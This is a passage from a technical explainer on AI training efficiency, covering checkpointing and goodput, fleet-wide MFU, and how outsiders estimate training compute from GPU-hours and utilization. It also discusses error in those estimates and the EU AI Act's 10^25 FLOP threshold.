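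They also made checkpoints cheaper. Each GPU copies its data to the main memory of its machine, which takes several seconds, and then goes back to training while another process moves the copy to permanent storage. This matters because frequent checkpoints reduce the amount of lost work but interrupt training more often. If saving pauses the run for s seconds, checkpoints are c seconds apart and failures are T seconds apart on average, the share of time lost is roughly:

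**s / c + c / (2T)**

Checkpointing takes time to save, and each failure loses the work done since the last checkpoint, which on average is half the interval between checkpoints. If each save pauses training for a time s and failures are an average time T apart, the total loss is lowest when the interval is c = √(2sT). With a failure every 3.1 hours and a pause of 60 seconds, the best interval is about 19 minutes and the run loses 10% of its time. With a pause of five seconds, the best interval is under six minutes and the loss is 3%.

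Some restarts are avoidable. ByteDance's network connections occasionally dropped for a few seconds, and the communication software timed out before they returned. The engineers raised the software's time limit above the default.

### Goodput in a recent run

Beam's pretraining had a goodput of 77.0% over 21.9 days, or about 83% excluding the 1.7 days when the cluster was doing other work.

The median time from a failure to the first new step was 9.7 minutes, of which 5.5 went to detecting the problem, shutting down and finding replacement machines, and 4.2 to starting the training software. But the time lost, excluding the 1.7 days, averaged about 47 minutes per recovery, so a few long outages and the repeated work must have taken far more time than the typical restart.

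The engineers relaunched the run for the last fifth of the steps with all the fixes they had collected, including better hardware fault detection and a different checkpoint frequency. Goodput rose from 73.2% to 92.3%, though luck may have played a part because that period lasted only 3.4 days. In the next two training stages, which used longer sequences, goodput was 81.3% over 69 hours and 86.1% over 25 hours.

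Goodput also doesn't account for Beam's slow return to full speed after each restart. In 19 cases, the cluster crashed again before reaching full speed. Slow steps still count as productive time, so this loss lowers MFU instead. Multiplying goodput by MFU therefore requires Beam's average MFU of 18%, which gives 14%, close to the 13% calculated earlier from the number of tokens. Using its steady MFU of 21% would give 16%, which is too high.

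Amazon's figure for its Nova models, up to 97%, is higher than any of these, but it is a weekly average from a good week. *Data centers use as little as 60% of power consumed* (Cawley, 2026) reports NVIDIA's claim that failures and restarts account for 10% of the power used in data centres as a whole. That can't be converted directly into goodput, because a waiting chip uses less power than a busy one. The share of time lost could well be more than 10%.

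### NVIDIA's fleet averages

Even a company with plenty of work keeps some chips out of its training runs as spares. Reflection AI used 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack for the main run and kept the other eight for less important jobs that it could interrupt when something failed. At 64 per rack, Beam's 6,144 GPUs would have occupied 96 racks containing 6,912 GPUs, so 11% of the chips were outside the run from the start.

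Most published MFU figures come from large, carefully tuned runs, but companies also run many smaller experiments, which lower the average. When Pedersen and colleagues reviewed a group of NVIDIA's internal clusters, training MFU averaged about 20% over two weeks, below the 35% to 50% they say is considered healthy. Most of the workloads had no reported MFU, and some of the reported values were wrong, so the true average could be quite different.

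The average also depends on how jobs are weighted. In the separate sample of 608 NVIDIA jobs used to test the hardware counters, the mean MFU was 25.1% with every job counted equally. Weighting each job by its number of GPUs lowers the mean to about 23%, mainly because some of the largest jobs had low MFU. The nine jobs on 5,888 GPUs averaged 13.6%. A proper fleet average would also weight each job by how long it ran.

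A larger set of fleet measurements, which NVIDIA reported in a December 2026 post, gives an even lower number. It covers 54.8 million GPU-hours, equivalent to about 6,250 GPUs running for a year. General language-model training averaged 17.2%, while the best-tuned runs reached 30% to 40%. These figures appear in an AI-generated summary at the top of the post, so they deserve some caution.

These figures also measure TFU, which counts repeated work and padding, so the useful share was probably lower still. The 20% and 17.2% averages use different measures and cover different jobs, so the drop doesn't show that NVIDIA's clusters became less efficient.

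Both averages cover only chips assigned to training jobs, so neither is the full fleet utilization defined above. If training jobs averaged 20% MFU and 90% goodput and occupied 80% of the chips, fleet utilization would be about 14%.

### The xAI memo

In 2026, The Information reported that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had an MFU of around 11% "in recent weeks". The figure came from a person who had seen it in an internal memo. According to the article, xAI had around 500,000 NVIDIA GPUs in total, and Business Insider was the first to report on the memo.

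Business Insider's *XAI reorganizes its engineering team ahead of SpaceX IPO* describes a memo from Michael Nicolls, a SpaceX executive who had become xAI's president. Nicolls called the training performance of xAI's computing systems "embarrassingly low" and planned to improve it significantly within two months. The article doesn't mention the 11% figure or the number of GPUs, so the only source for the percentage is one unnamed person.

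The figure is hard to interpret because the published accounts leave out which jobs and chips it covered and whether it included chips that had no job. The Information describes training as "bursty", with quiet periods while researchers study their results. Those periods would lower a fleet average but not the MFU of a run. A figure of 11% could result from an MFU of 40%, a goodput of 90% and 30% of chips in use, or from an MFU of 13% and a goodput of 85% with every chip in use. xAI would need more jobs to run on its chips in the first case and better training software in the second.

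It is also unclear which peak xAI used. If it was the H100's 8-bit peak, 11% of it would be 22% of the 16-bit peak, about the same as Beam's MFU.

MFU measures how much useful arithmetic chips do, not how many of them are switched on. All 550,000 of xAI's GPUs could have been running training jobs around the clock at an MFU of 11%. Some coverage, such as Mujtaba's *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs*, took the figure to mean that the company can use only 11% of its GPUs, the equivalent of about 60,000. By that reasoning, more than half of the GPUs that trained Llama 3.1 405B would have been idle, although they were all working on the same run.

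The 60,000 GPUs in this comparison would have to run at 100% of their peak, which no training run achieves. At an MFU of 40%, about 150,000 GPUs would match the output of 550,000 at 11%. xAI was therefore getting a little more than a quarter of the output that a well-tuned run would get from the same GPUs.

Mujtaba also compares xAI with Meta and Google, whose fleets supposedly reach 43% and 46% utilization. Those percentages match the highest MFU reported for Llama 3.1 405B and the MFU of PaLM, which are figures for single training runs. If the two companies' clusters were at all like NVIDIA's, their fleet averages would be lower.

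Even so, 11% is not a good result. A researcher at a rival company told The Information that it was "appallingly low", but also said that most of xAI's competitors struggled to get above 40%.

### Why reinforcement learning lowers the average

Fleet averages also depend on what the chips are doing. In its post, NVIDIA expects lower values for jobs that generate text and for reinforcement learning, which involves generating many attempts.

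In pretraining, the whole text is known in advance, so a chip can process thousands of tokens each time it reads the parameters from memory. When a model generates text, it has to finish each token before starting the next. For each new token, the chip reads two bytes per active parameter in 16-bit format and performs two FLOPs with them. At one FLOP per byte, memory bandwidth limits the H100 NVL to less than 0.5% of its peak FLOP/s.

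Generating many texts at once helps, because the chip can use each parameter it reads for all of them. The H100 NVL would need to generate at least 214 texts at a time before its arithmetic, rather than its memory, became the limit. In a mixture-of-experts model where each token uses 8 of 256 experts, each expert receives only one token in 32 on average, so the GPUs sharing a copy of the model would have to work on nearly 7,000 texts at once to reach that point.

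Attention makes this harder. For every text in progress, the GPU stores intermediate results from all the earlier tokens and reads them again for each new one. Different texts can't normally share these results, so larger batches don't make the reading more efficient. The stored results also fill up the memory, so Reflection AI had to limit the number of texts in progress. A GPU can therefore use almost all of its memory bandwidth and still have a very low MFU.

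The GPUs that update the model can't use an attempt until the model has finished it and the software has graded it. Some attempts take much longer than others, especially when the model has to run code or search the web. If the trainer waits for a whole batch, the training GPUs sit idle until the slowest attempt is ready. If that takes 40 minutes and the update takes five, the training GPUs would be busy only a ninth of the time.

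Reflection AI avoided much of this waiting by letting the two groups of GPUs work independently. The trainer used finished attempts while the other GPUs continued with the rest. The trainer's speed still depended on the supply of finished attempts. Only about 16% to 20% of the run's GPUs were updating the model. These GPUs also recomputed all their activations, which pretraining hadn't required, so at most three quarters of their operations could count towards MFU.

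*Beam Model Technical Report* gives no MFU for this stage, but a hypothetical example shows how much the stage could lower a company's average. If a fifth of the GPUs train at an MFU of 20% and the rest generate text at 5%, the stage averages 8%. A company that used half its chips for this stage and half for pretraining at 40% would average 24%, before any losses from failures or idle chips.

Failures disrupt reinforcement learning less. Reflection AI's system could replace a failed generating GPU while the rest of the run continued, and only a failure in the trainer or the coordinating software required a full restart. When one large fault took down several racks, the run lost only about 7% of the groups of attempts in one batch.

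## How do outsiders estimate training compute from chips, time and utilization?

Few developers of leading models publish how much compute a training run used, so outsiders have to estimate it. They can count the operations that the model and its training data require, or work out how many the chips could have performed in the time available. Only the hardware method needs a value for utilization, and the right value is often lower than the MFU a developer reports.

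### Counting the operations

The counting method is the rule C ≈ 6ND, or six operations per active parameter per token. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies it to 12 small open models. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B has 8 billion parameters and trained on 36 trillion tokens:

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (36 × 10^12) ≈ 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP

A Llama model of the same size, trained on 15 trillion tokens, needed 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, less than half as much.

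The calculation doesn't involve the chips or the length of the run, so a badly tuned cluster would have taken longer to train Qwen3-8B, but the count would be the same. Steps repeated after a crash don't affect it either, as long as the published number of tokens leaves them out.

### Starting from the chips

The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

**C = number of chips × seconds × peak speed per chip × utilization**

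Epoch AI describes how it finds the inputs for these estimates in its *Estimation* guide. Some developers publish the number of chips and the length of the run, while others give only their product, in chip-days or GPU-hours. If the type of chip is missing, Epoch AI may infer it from the developer and the year, for example by assuming that Google used the TPUs it had at the time. It can often guess a missing number format too, since most models before 2019 used 32-bit numbers. For large runs, it considers 30% to 50% utilization typical.

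The guide's worked example is ImageGPT, a 2020 model from OpenAI that generates images. OpenAI wrote that one version, iGPT-L, took roughly 2,500 V100-days to train.

1. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so 2,500 V100-days are 2.16 × 10^8 chip-seconds.
2. A V100's 16-bit peak is 125 trillion FLOP/s. At that speed, the chips would have performed 2.7 × 10^22 FLOP.
3. At an assumed utilization of 30%, they performed **8.1 × 10^21 FLOP**.

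OpenAI supplied only the number of V100-days. Epoch AI assumed 30% utilization, and it assumed the 16-bit format because a major company trained the model in 2020.

Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has enough information, because the hardware method usually requires a guess at utilization. Few developers publish that figure, and Epoch AI had a value for only 22 models in its analysis of compute growth. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) selected 276 models from Epoch AI's database and took utilization from the original publications where possible.

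The peak speed can be uncertain as well. The developers of MedBERT, a medical language model, reported a week of training on one V100, but not the number format or whether the software used the tensor cores. Epoch AI estimates that these missing details could change the compute estimate by a factor of four.

When a developer publishes the parameters, tokens and GPU-hours, anyone can run both methods and calculate the utilization that makes them agree:

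**implied utilization = 6ND / (GPU-hours × 3,600 × peak speed)**

This utilization figure is an average over all the hours in the published total. If those hours include time lost to failures, the figure corresponds to MFU multiplied by goodput. It also leaves out attention FLOPs, which most MFU figures count in full or at half. Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3 are two large models with enough published detail for this test.

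### Llama 3.1 405B

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained a model with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens. The counting method gives 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP for that run. Meta's figure is 3.8 × 10^25, so it probably used the same method and left out attention.

For the hardware method, *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) gives 30.84 million H100-hours, equivalent to about 78 days on 16,384 GPUs. At the 16-bit peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s, one H100-hour is 3.56 × 10^18 FLOP, so the GPUs could have performed 1.10 × 10^26 FLOP over the run. Training compute of 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP therefore implies a utilization of 34.5%.

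Meta reports 41% to 43% MFU for the main stage of training and 38% for the stage with the longest sequences. Lost time explains part of the gap. Meta says more than 90% of the elapsed time went into useful training. If it was 90%, the GPUs must have averaged about 38% MFU while training.

Attention could explain much of the rest. NVIDIA uses the same model as a benchmark and counts 2.17 × 10^16 FLOPs for a sequence of 8,192 tokens, 9% more than the 1.99 × 10^16 from the 6ND rule. If Meta's MFU formula counts attention in a similar way, the outside estimate should include it too, which raises the implied utilization to 37.6%.

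Meta also trained the model on about 800 billion tokens in longer sequences, apparently on top of the 15.6 trillion. Longer sequences need more arithmetic per token. With sequences of 131,072 tokens and full attention, attention alone takes about 3.2 trillion FLOPs per token, compared with 2.4 trillion for the parameters. Meta lengthened the sequences in six stages and doesn't say how many tokens each stage used, so this training could have added anywhere from 2.1 to 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

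The table adds these pieces one at a time.

| Work included | FLOP | Average over all GPU-hours | During training steps, with 10% of the time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters only, 15.6 trillion tokens | 3.8 × 10^25 | 34.5% | 38% |
| Plus attention | 4.1 × 10^25 | 37.6% | 42% |
| Plus 800 billion tokens in longer sequences | 4.3–4.6 × 10^25 | 40–42% | 44–46% |

The MFU in the last row is higher than any that Meta reports, so the three explanations can't all apply in full. Meta may have lost less than 10% of its time, or its MFU formula may count only half of the attention FLOPs.

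Other effects work in the opposite direction. Meta's MFU figures are for batches of 16 million tokens, but the first 2.87 trillion tokens, 18% of the total, were processed in smaller batches. Utilization was probably lower then, unless Meta also used fewer GPUs. Midday heat reduced the GPUs' clock speed and slowed training by 1% to 2%. The 30.84 million hours may also include work after pretraining, which usually has a low MFU. The published figures aren't detailed enough to show how much each effect contributed.

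An outsider with only the GPU-hours would have to assume about 35% utilization to get Meta's figure of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Using the reported MFU of 41% would give 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

### DeepSeek-V3

*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 37 billion active parameters, 14.8 trillion tokens and 2.664 million H800-hours for pretraining. The calculation is the same as for Llama:

1. The model required 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.29 × 10^24 FLOP.
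2. At the 16-bit peak, which is the same as the H100's, the GPUs could have performed 9.48 × 10^24 FLOP.
3. The implied utilization is **34.6%** of the 16-bit peak, or **17.3%** of the 8-bit peak.

The result is almost the same as Llama's, but the gap to the reported MFU has a different cause. DeepSeek's reported MFU of 39% or 44% for timed steps falls to about 34.2% when attention is excluded. That is slightly below the implied 34.6%, so lost time does not explain the gap.

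A run of almost two months on 2,048 GPUs would normally lose some time to failures. DeepSeek says unstable training never forced it to return to an earlier checkpoint, but hardware could still have failed. It is more likely that the 2.664 million GPU-hours leave out interruptions than that there were none. DeepSeek reports that each trillion tokens took 180,000 GPU-hours, and at that rate 14.8 trillion tokens take exactly 2,664,000. DeepSeek may therefore have calculated the total from its normal training speed instead of adding up logged hours.

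The pretraining hours amount to 54 days on the full cluster. DeepSeek says only that pretraining took less than two months, so the cluster could have lost several days on top of those 54.

The GPU-hours and the token count also have to cover the same training stages. DeepSeek's better-known total of 2.788 million GPU-hours includes 119,000 for training on longer sequences and 5,000 for post-training. Dividing the pretraining FLOPs by this total would lower the implied utilization to 33.1%.

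Choosing the wrong peak causes a much larger error. Someone who knew that DeepSeek trained in FP8 might multiply the 8-bit peak by a typical utilization of 40%. That would give 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP, 2.3 times the correct figure. Typical values such as 40% come mostly from runs measured against the 16-bit peak, so an estimate that uses them needs the 16-bit peak too, even if the run used FP8.

The right utilization value also depends on what the hours include. An MFU measured from timed steps suits a total like DeepSeek's, which seems to cover only productive time. A total that includes failures, or all the time between a run's first and last day, needs a lower value. To match a 6ND count, the utilization should also exclude attention FLOPs.

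### From operations back to hours

Researchers also use the hardware method in reverse, to estimate GPU-hours and costs from a known number of operations. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, did this for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese AI companies that published their research spending when they went public. They divided each model's estimated FLOPs by the peak speed and the utilization, then multiplied the resulting GPU-hours by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per hour.

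For pretraining on H800s, they assumed an MFU of 15% to 35%, lower than Epoch AI's usual values because the H800's connections are slower than the H100's. At that utilization, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would take 0.8 million to 1.9 million GPU-hours. DeepSeek-V3's implied utilization is at the top of this range, which seems reasonable because DeepSeek tuned its software unusually well and benefited from using FP8.

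Some of their other inputs are less certain. For reinforcement learning, they give an MFU of 5% to 20% in the main text but 1% to 10% in the appendix. They use 1,513 trillion FLOP/s as the H800's 8-bit peak, although the usual figure is 1,979 trillion. Their figure is twice the 16-bit peak of the H100's PCIe card, so it may come from the specifications of a different version of the chip. This discrepancy affects only one model in their sample, MiniMax-M2.

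### When the developer publishes neither parameters nor tokens

Around mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models that it believed took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. It could estimate training compute purely from the number of parameters and tokens for only seven of them. Inflection AI had published a figure for Inflection-2, and the rest required other kinds of evidence.

Some estimates start from the cost of training. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and Epoch AI used this to derive a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP. As an illustration, $30 million at $2 per hour would pay for 15 million H100-hours, which at 40% utilization would perform 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. This method requires guessing the rental price as well as the utilization.

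A developer may also state its model's training compute relative to another model's. Inflection AI said that Inflection-2.5 used 40% as much compute as GPT-4, whose training compute Epoch AI estimates at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Inflection-2.5 would then have used 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, less than the 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP for the older Inflection-2. Because Inflection-2.5 did better on a range of tests, Epoch AI assumed that it had used at least as much compute as Inflection-2.

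For several models, the best evidence of training compute is how well they perform. Epoch AI uses models whose training compute it knows to fit a curve for each benchmark, showing how scores rise with compute. It then reads off the compute that matches the score of the model in question on each curve, and takes the median across benchmarks. This method requires no information about chips, hours or utilization.

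Epoch AI tested the method by leaving out known models one at a time and estimating their compute from the rest. The estimates were wrong by an average factor of 2.2. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high, while one for Llama 3.1 405B was about a third too low.

Developers keep finding ways to get better models from the same compute, so curves relating benchmark scores to training compute in older models will overestimate the compute used for a new one. Epoch AI restricts the comparison to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family, and it declined to estimate Gemini 2.0 Pro this way because the model came out later than the others. It also excludes reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, whose scores depend partly on how long they work on each question.

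### GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in early 2025 without stating its size, training data or how long it took to train. To estimate its cost, Epoch AI used its own analysis of satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona, and another organisation's estimate of the cluster. It estimated that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, probably from May to September 2024.

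Epoch AI then estimated the cost by multiplying the GPU-hours by a rental price. It explained that it had better evidence about the cluster and the duration than about the FLOPs. This cost estimate doesn't require a utilization figure, but estimating training compute from the same inputs does. The table assumes 40% utilization, the middle of Epoch AI's typical range. The table's middle row uses the geometric mean of each range.

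| Case | H100s | Days | GPU-hours (million) | Training compute at 40% (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40,000 | 90 | 86 | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| Middle | 63,000 | 122 | 185 | 2.6 × 10^26 |
| High | 100,000 | 165 | 396 | 5.6 × 10^26 |

The low and high cases each combine two unlikely values, so the true figure is probably closer to the middle. In the middle case, a utilization of 30% would give 2.0 × 10^26 FLOP and 50% would give 3.3 × 10^26. Uncertainty about the cluster and the dates is therefore considerably larger than uncertainty about utilization.

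Epoch AI's list of large models gives a much lower estimate for GPT-4.5, 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, apparently based on benchmark scores. The two estimates are hard to reconcile, because 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP would imply utilization of only about 10% in the middle case and 21% in the low case.

The benchmark estimate is probably the wrong one, because benchmarks underestimate the compute behind a model that performs badly for its size, as GPT-4.5 may. Josh You of Epoch AI says in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

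Extrapolating from earlier models can give the wrong estimate, as it did for GPT-5. According to Transformer, each new GPT generation had been about 100 times larger than the last, and continuing that pattern would have required 10^27 FLOP to pretrain GPT-5. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI put more of its effort into post-training a smaller model.

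### Testing other estimates for consistency

Dividing an outsider's FLOP estimate for a closed model by the GPU-hour estimate shows whether the two are compatible. For GPT-4, they are. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) gives a training time of 90 to 100 days, and press reports put the cluster at about 25,000 A100s. Together with Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, these figures imply a utilization of 31% to 35%, close to the values for Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3. This shows that the assumed utilization was reasonable, but it doesn't independently confirm the FLOP estimate, because Epoch AI derived that estimate from the hardware and the duration.

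The estimates for xAI's Grok 4 fit together less well. Epoch AI estimates that training took 246 million H100-hours, based on what it knew about Grok 3 and assumptions about how much xAI had scaled up. It also estimates the training compute at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the most of any known run. Together, these estimates imply a utilization of 57% of the 16-bit peak, well above the 30% to 46% reported for most very large runs.

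At 35% to 40% utilization, the same GPU-hours would give 3.1 × 10^26 to 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Utilization of 57% would be more plausible if xAI trained in FP8, since 57% of the 16-bit peak is 28% of the 8-bit peak. It would be less plausible if much of the time went into reinforcement learning, when utilization is usually low. Epoch AI warns that xAI's statements are often vague and that both estimates are very uncertain.

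The evidence for Grok 3 has a similar gap. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon* reports Musk saying that pretraining took ten times as much compute as Grok 2, and gives the cluster size as around 100,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP for Grok 2. Ten times that is 3.0 × 10^26, but Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 3 is 4.6 × 10^26.

On 100,000 H100s at 40% utilization, training would take 88 days under the lower figure and 135 days under the higher one, so reliable start and end dates would help to choose between them. Musk's "10X" may also be a round number, and it covers only pretraining.

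### Which work the estimate covers

Estimates of this kind usually cover only the run that produced the released model. Developers also use compute for experiments, failed attempts and models they never release. Cottier and colleagues assumed that developing a model takes between 1.2 and 4 times as much compute as its final run. Denain and Wu found that final runs made up about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research compute, 12% of Z.ai's and 23% of MiniMax's. Final runs' shares of actual FLOPs are probably somewhat higher, because experiments tend to have lower utilization.

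Even the final run can be hard to define. If a large model writes training text for a smaller one, the smaller model's total could include the operations used to write that text, or even to train the larger model. The counting method includes neither, because it uses only the number of tokens the smaller model trained on.

A developer's statement can limit outside estimates without revealing details. In December 2026, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed to Anthropic's disclosure that most of the Claude models it released that year had used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including reinforcement learning. Epoch AI had estimated 1.5 × 10^26 for Claude Opus 4, released in 2025, with a likely range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. Anthropic's statement doesn't cover that model and allows for exceptions, but it makes the lower part of the range look more plausible.

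## How much error does an assumed utilization introduce, and when does it matter?

A hardware-based estimate of training compute is proportional to the utilization that the analyst assumes, so a wrong assumption has an easily calculated effect:

**estimated compute / true compute = assumed utilization / true utilization**

If an analyst assumes 40% utilization and the true figure is 50%, the compute estimate is 20% too low. If the true figure is 30%, the estimate is a third too high. The estimate is twice the correct value at 20%, and 3.6 times at 11%, the figure reported for xAI.

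Large errors are mostly overestimates. Hardly any run exceeds 60% of the 16-bit peak, so a compute estimate that assumes 40% utilization is rarely less than two thirds of the true value. But some runs average well under 20% once lost time is included, and for those the estimate is more than double the true value.

When researchers estimate GPU-hours or cost from a run's operation count, the error has the opposite sign. If they assume 40% utilization for a run that achieved 20%, their estimate is half the true value.

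### Compared with the other unknowns

How much an assumed utilization adds to the total uncertainty depends on how well the analyst knows the other inputs. For GPT-4.5, the number of chips and the training duration are also uncertain.

Because the inputs multiply, it is easiest to combine their uncertainties on a logarithmic scale. Let f be the factor that separates the middle of a range from either end. For the number of chips, the middle is about 63,000 (the geometric mean) and f is 1.58. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and the combined factor F is:

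**ln F = √((ln f₁)² + (ln f₂)² + (ln f₃)²)**

| Input | Range | Factor either side of the middle | Share of the combined uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of H100s | 40,000–100,000 | 1.58 | 57% |
| Duration | 90–165 days | 1.35 | 25% |
| Utilization | 30–50% | 1.29 | 18% |
| All three | | 1.83 | 100% |

The middle estimate is about 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP, and dividing or multiplying it by 1.83 gives a range of 1.4 to 4.7 × 10^26. Knowing the exact utilization would only reduce the factor from 1.83 to 1.73, while knowing the exact number of chips would reduce it to 1.49.

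This result depends on the 30% to 50% range being right. If utilization could be anywhere from 15% to 50%, it becomes the largest source of uncertainty, accounting for 55% of the total. The combined uncertainty factor rises to 2.26, and the compute estimate then ranges from 0.8 to 4.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

The number format has only a few possible values, so it is hard to include in this calculation. Switching from the 16-bit to the 8-bit peak at the same utilization doubles the estimate, which is a bigger change than raising utilization from 30% to 50%.

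When a developer publishes its GPU-hours, utilization is almost the only unknown in a compute estimate, but the total error is usually small. For Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, assuming 40% of the 16-bit peak would give estimates about 16% above the 6ND count.

### Epoch AI's confidence bands

Epoch AI labels the estimates in its database "Confident", "Likely" or "Speculative". The labels stand for 90% confidence intervals that extend a factor of 3, 10 or 31 in each direction.

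If utilization is the only missing input, the estimate normally counts as Confident, because language models typically reach 30% to 50% and the resulting error is far smaller than the factor of three that rating allows. An estimate that assumes 40% stays within that limit as long as the true figure is above about 13%. Beam's average over its whole pretraining period was just under that threshold, and xAI's reported 11% is clearly below it.

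Other missing information puts an estimate in a wider error band. Uncertainty about MedBERT's number format and use of tensor cores could change its compute estimate fourfold, which can make the estimate Likely. GPT-4 is Speculative because Epoch AI relied on secondhand reports about its hardware and training time. The label reflects the least certain of a model's compute, parameter count and dataset size, so a model with a good compute estimate can still have a poor label.

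The factor of 1.83 for GPT-4.5 is much narrower than these bands, but it holds only if the reports about the cluster and the dates are right. Epoch AI's other figure for the same model, 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, lies well outside the range calculated above. Even if that figure is wrong, the disagreement is a reason to prefer wider bands for closed models.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, compared hardware and counting estimates for 23 models whose developers had published enough detail for both. The estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 (± 0.68). The comparison isn't an independent check, because it used Epoch AI's data and one author, Jaime Sevilla, also co-wrote Epoch AI's earlier guidance on estimating compute. It also provides little evidence about developers that publish almost nothing.

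### Does 30% to 50% still hold?

Erben and colleagues give a range of 20% to 60% for language models, which is wider than Epoch AI's default. The evidence for that default is strongest for 16-bit pretraining on established chips. Training in 8-bit and 4-bit formats, newer chips and reinforcement learning each raise a different problem.

The table shows the effect of assuming 40% utilization in four cases where the speed is known. A value of 1.0 means the estimate is exact. The speeds for DeepSeek-V3 and Beam are averages over the published GPU-hours and the whole pretraining period, calculated with the 6ND rule. The developers reported the other two speeds themselves.

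| Run or test | Main format | Speed per GPU (trillion FLOP/s) | Estimate / actual, 16-bit peak | Estimate / actual, peak of the main format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | FP8 | 342 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama 4 Behemoth (if on H100s) | FP8 | 390 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Hu's test on 32 GB200s | 4-bit | 2,193 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| Beam | 16-bit | 287 | 3.1 | 3.1 |

For 8-bit training, the default utilization still works when applied to the 16-bit peak, but partly by luck, because the gain from FP8 offset other losses. A dense model trained efficiently in FP8 could exceed 50% of the 16-bit peak, as the small ZGCM-1 model did.

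For Hu's 4-bit test, the default utilization gives less than half the true compute when applied to the 16-bit peak and almost twice the true compute when applied to the 4-bit peak. The same model reached 43.6% utilization in 16-bit format, so the number format alone explains the error. A large 4-bit run would probably be slower per GPU than a test on 32 GPUs, which would make the 16-bit estimate more accurate and the 4-bit estimate less accurate.

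The evidence on newer chips is mixed. Beam's MFU was only 21% even in steady state, and a GB200 may sustain only about 55% of its peak on matrix multiplication alone. But NVIDIA's tests of DeepSeek-V3 on GB200s and GB300s reached 42% to 55% of the 16-bit peak. Software for a new chip also tends to improve, as the GPT-3 benchmark showed on H100s during 2024. Beam's result makes 20% a realistic possibility for an early run on these chips, though a single run doesn't rule out 40%.

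Reinforcement learning is the clearest exception. Denain and Wu assumed a utilization of at most 20% for it, far below the default. Erben and colleagues note that DeepSeek was the only developer of reasoning models that had shared details of its training methods or how it allocated compute.

Suppose a third of a model's GPU-hours went into pretraining at 35% utilization and two thirds into reinforcement learning at 8%. The average is 17%, so assuming 40% for all the hours would overestimate the total compute 2.4-fold. Applying 40% to the pretraining hours and ignoring reinforcement learning would underestimate it by only 22%. An analyst who can separate the two stages should give each its own utilization, and one who has only the total hours should assume a value much lower than 40%.

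### The European Union's 10^25 line

Errors of this size matter more when legal duties depend on a compute threshold. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities". Its provider, the company that places it on the market, must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and reduce serious risks.

The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines (European Commission, 2025) let providers estimate training compute by either method. The hardware formula is the same one outsiders use, with utilization averaged over the whole duration. Providers can use measured or expected values. If the number of chips changes during training, they can apply the formula to each period and add the results.

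The estimate should be accurate, in the provider's best judgement, to within 30% of the reported figure. For a reported 10^25 FLOP, the true value could be from 0.7 to 1.3 × 10^25. If utilization were the only uncertain input, assuming 40% would meet this standard if the true figure was between 28% and 52%. Beam's developers could not have relied on that assumption. The 28% to 52% range is almost exactly Epoch AI's default range, but it leaves no room for errors in the other inputs.

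The guidelines specify only the percentage of GPU utilization and don't mention MFU. A monitoring screen can show 100% "GPU utilization" for a run with an MFU of 20%, and a provider that used that figure would report five times the correct amount of compute. Two other rules suggest that MFU is the intended measure. Providers need not count activation recomputation, and every operation counts equally, whatever its precision.

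The Commission's own examples assume a utilization of 50%, at the top of Epoch AI's range. One is an image model that trained for 200,000 GPU-hours on A100s:

1. The training time is 200,000 × 3,600 = 7.2 × 10^8 GPU-seconds.
2. At the Commission's rounded peak of 300 trillion FLOP/s, the GPUs could have performed 2.16 × 10^23 FLOP.
3. At 50% utilization, they performed **1.08 × 10^23 FLOP**.

The guidelines use 10^23 FLOP, together with the kinds of content a model handles, as a guide to whether it counts as general-purpose. The image model is just above that threshold at an assumed utilization of 50%, but at 40% it would fall below it, at 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP. The Commission included the example to show how much compute models with about a billion parameters typically need, and did not use it to classify this one. Still, the example shows that an ordinary disagreement about utilization can move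 a model across a legal threshold.

The rules also specify which operations count toward the total. For the 10^25 threshold, providers should count the operations used to generate synthetic training data, including discarded samples, unless the data are publicly accessible. They can leave out evaluations, failed experiments and the training of a larger model that the new one learned from. A total based on a cluster's GPU-hours may include both the work that counts and the work that doesn't. Erben and colleagues had recommended excluding the generation of reusable synthetic data, partly because it is hard to tell from a dataset which model generated it.

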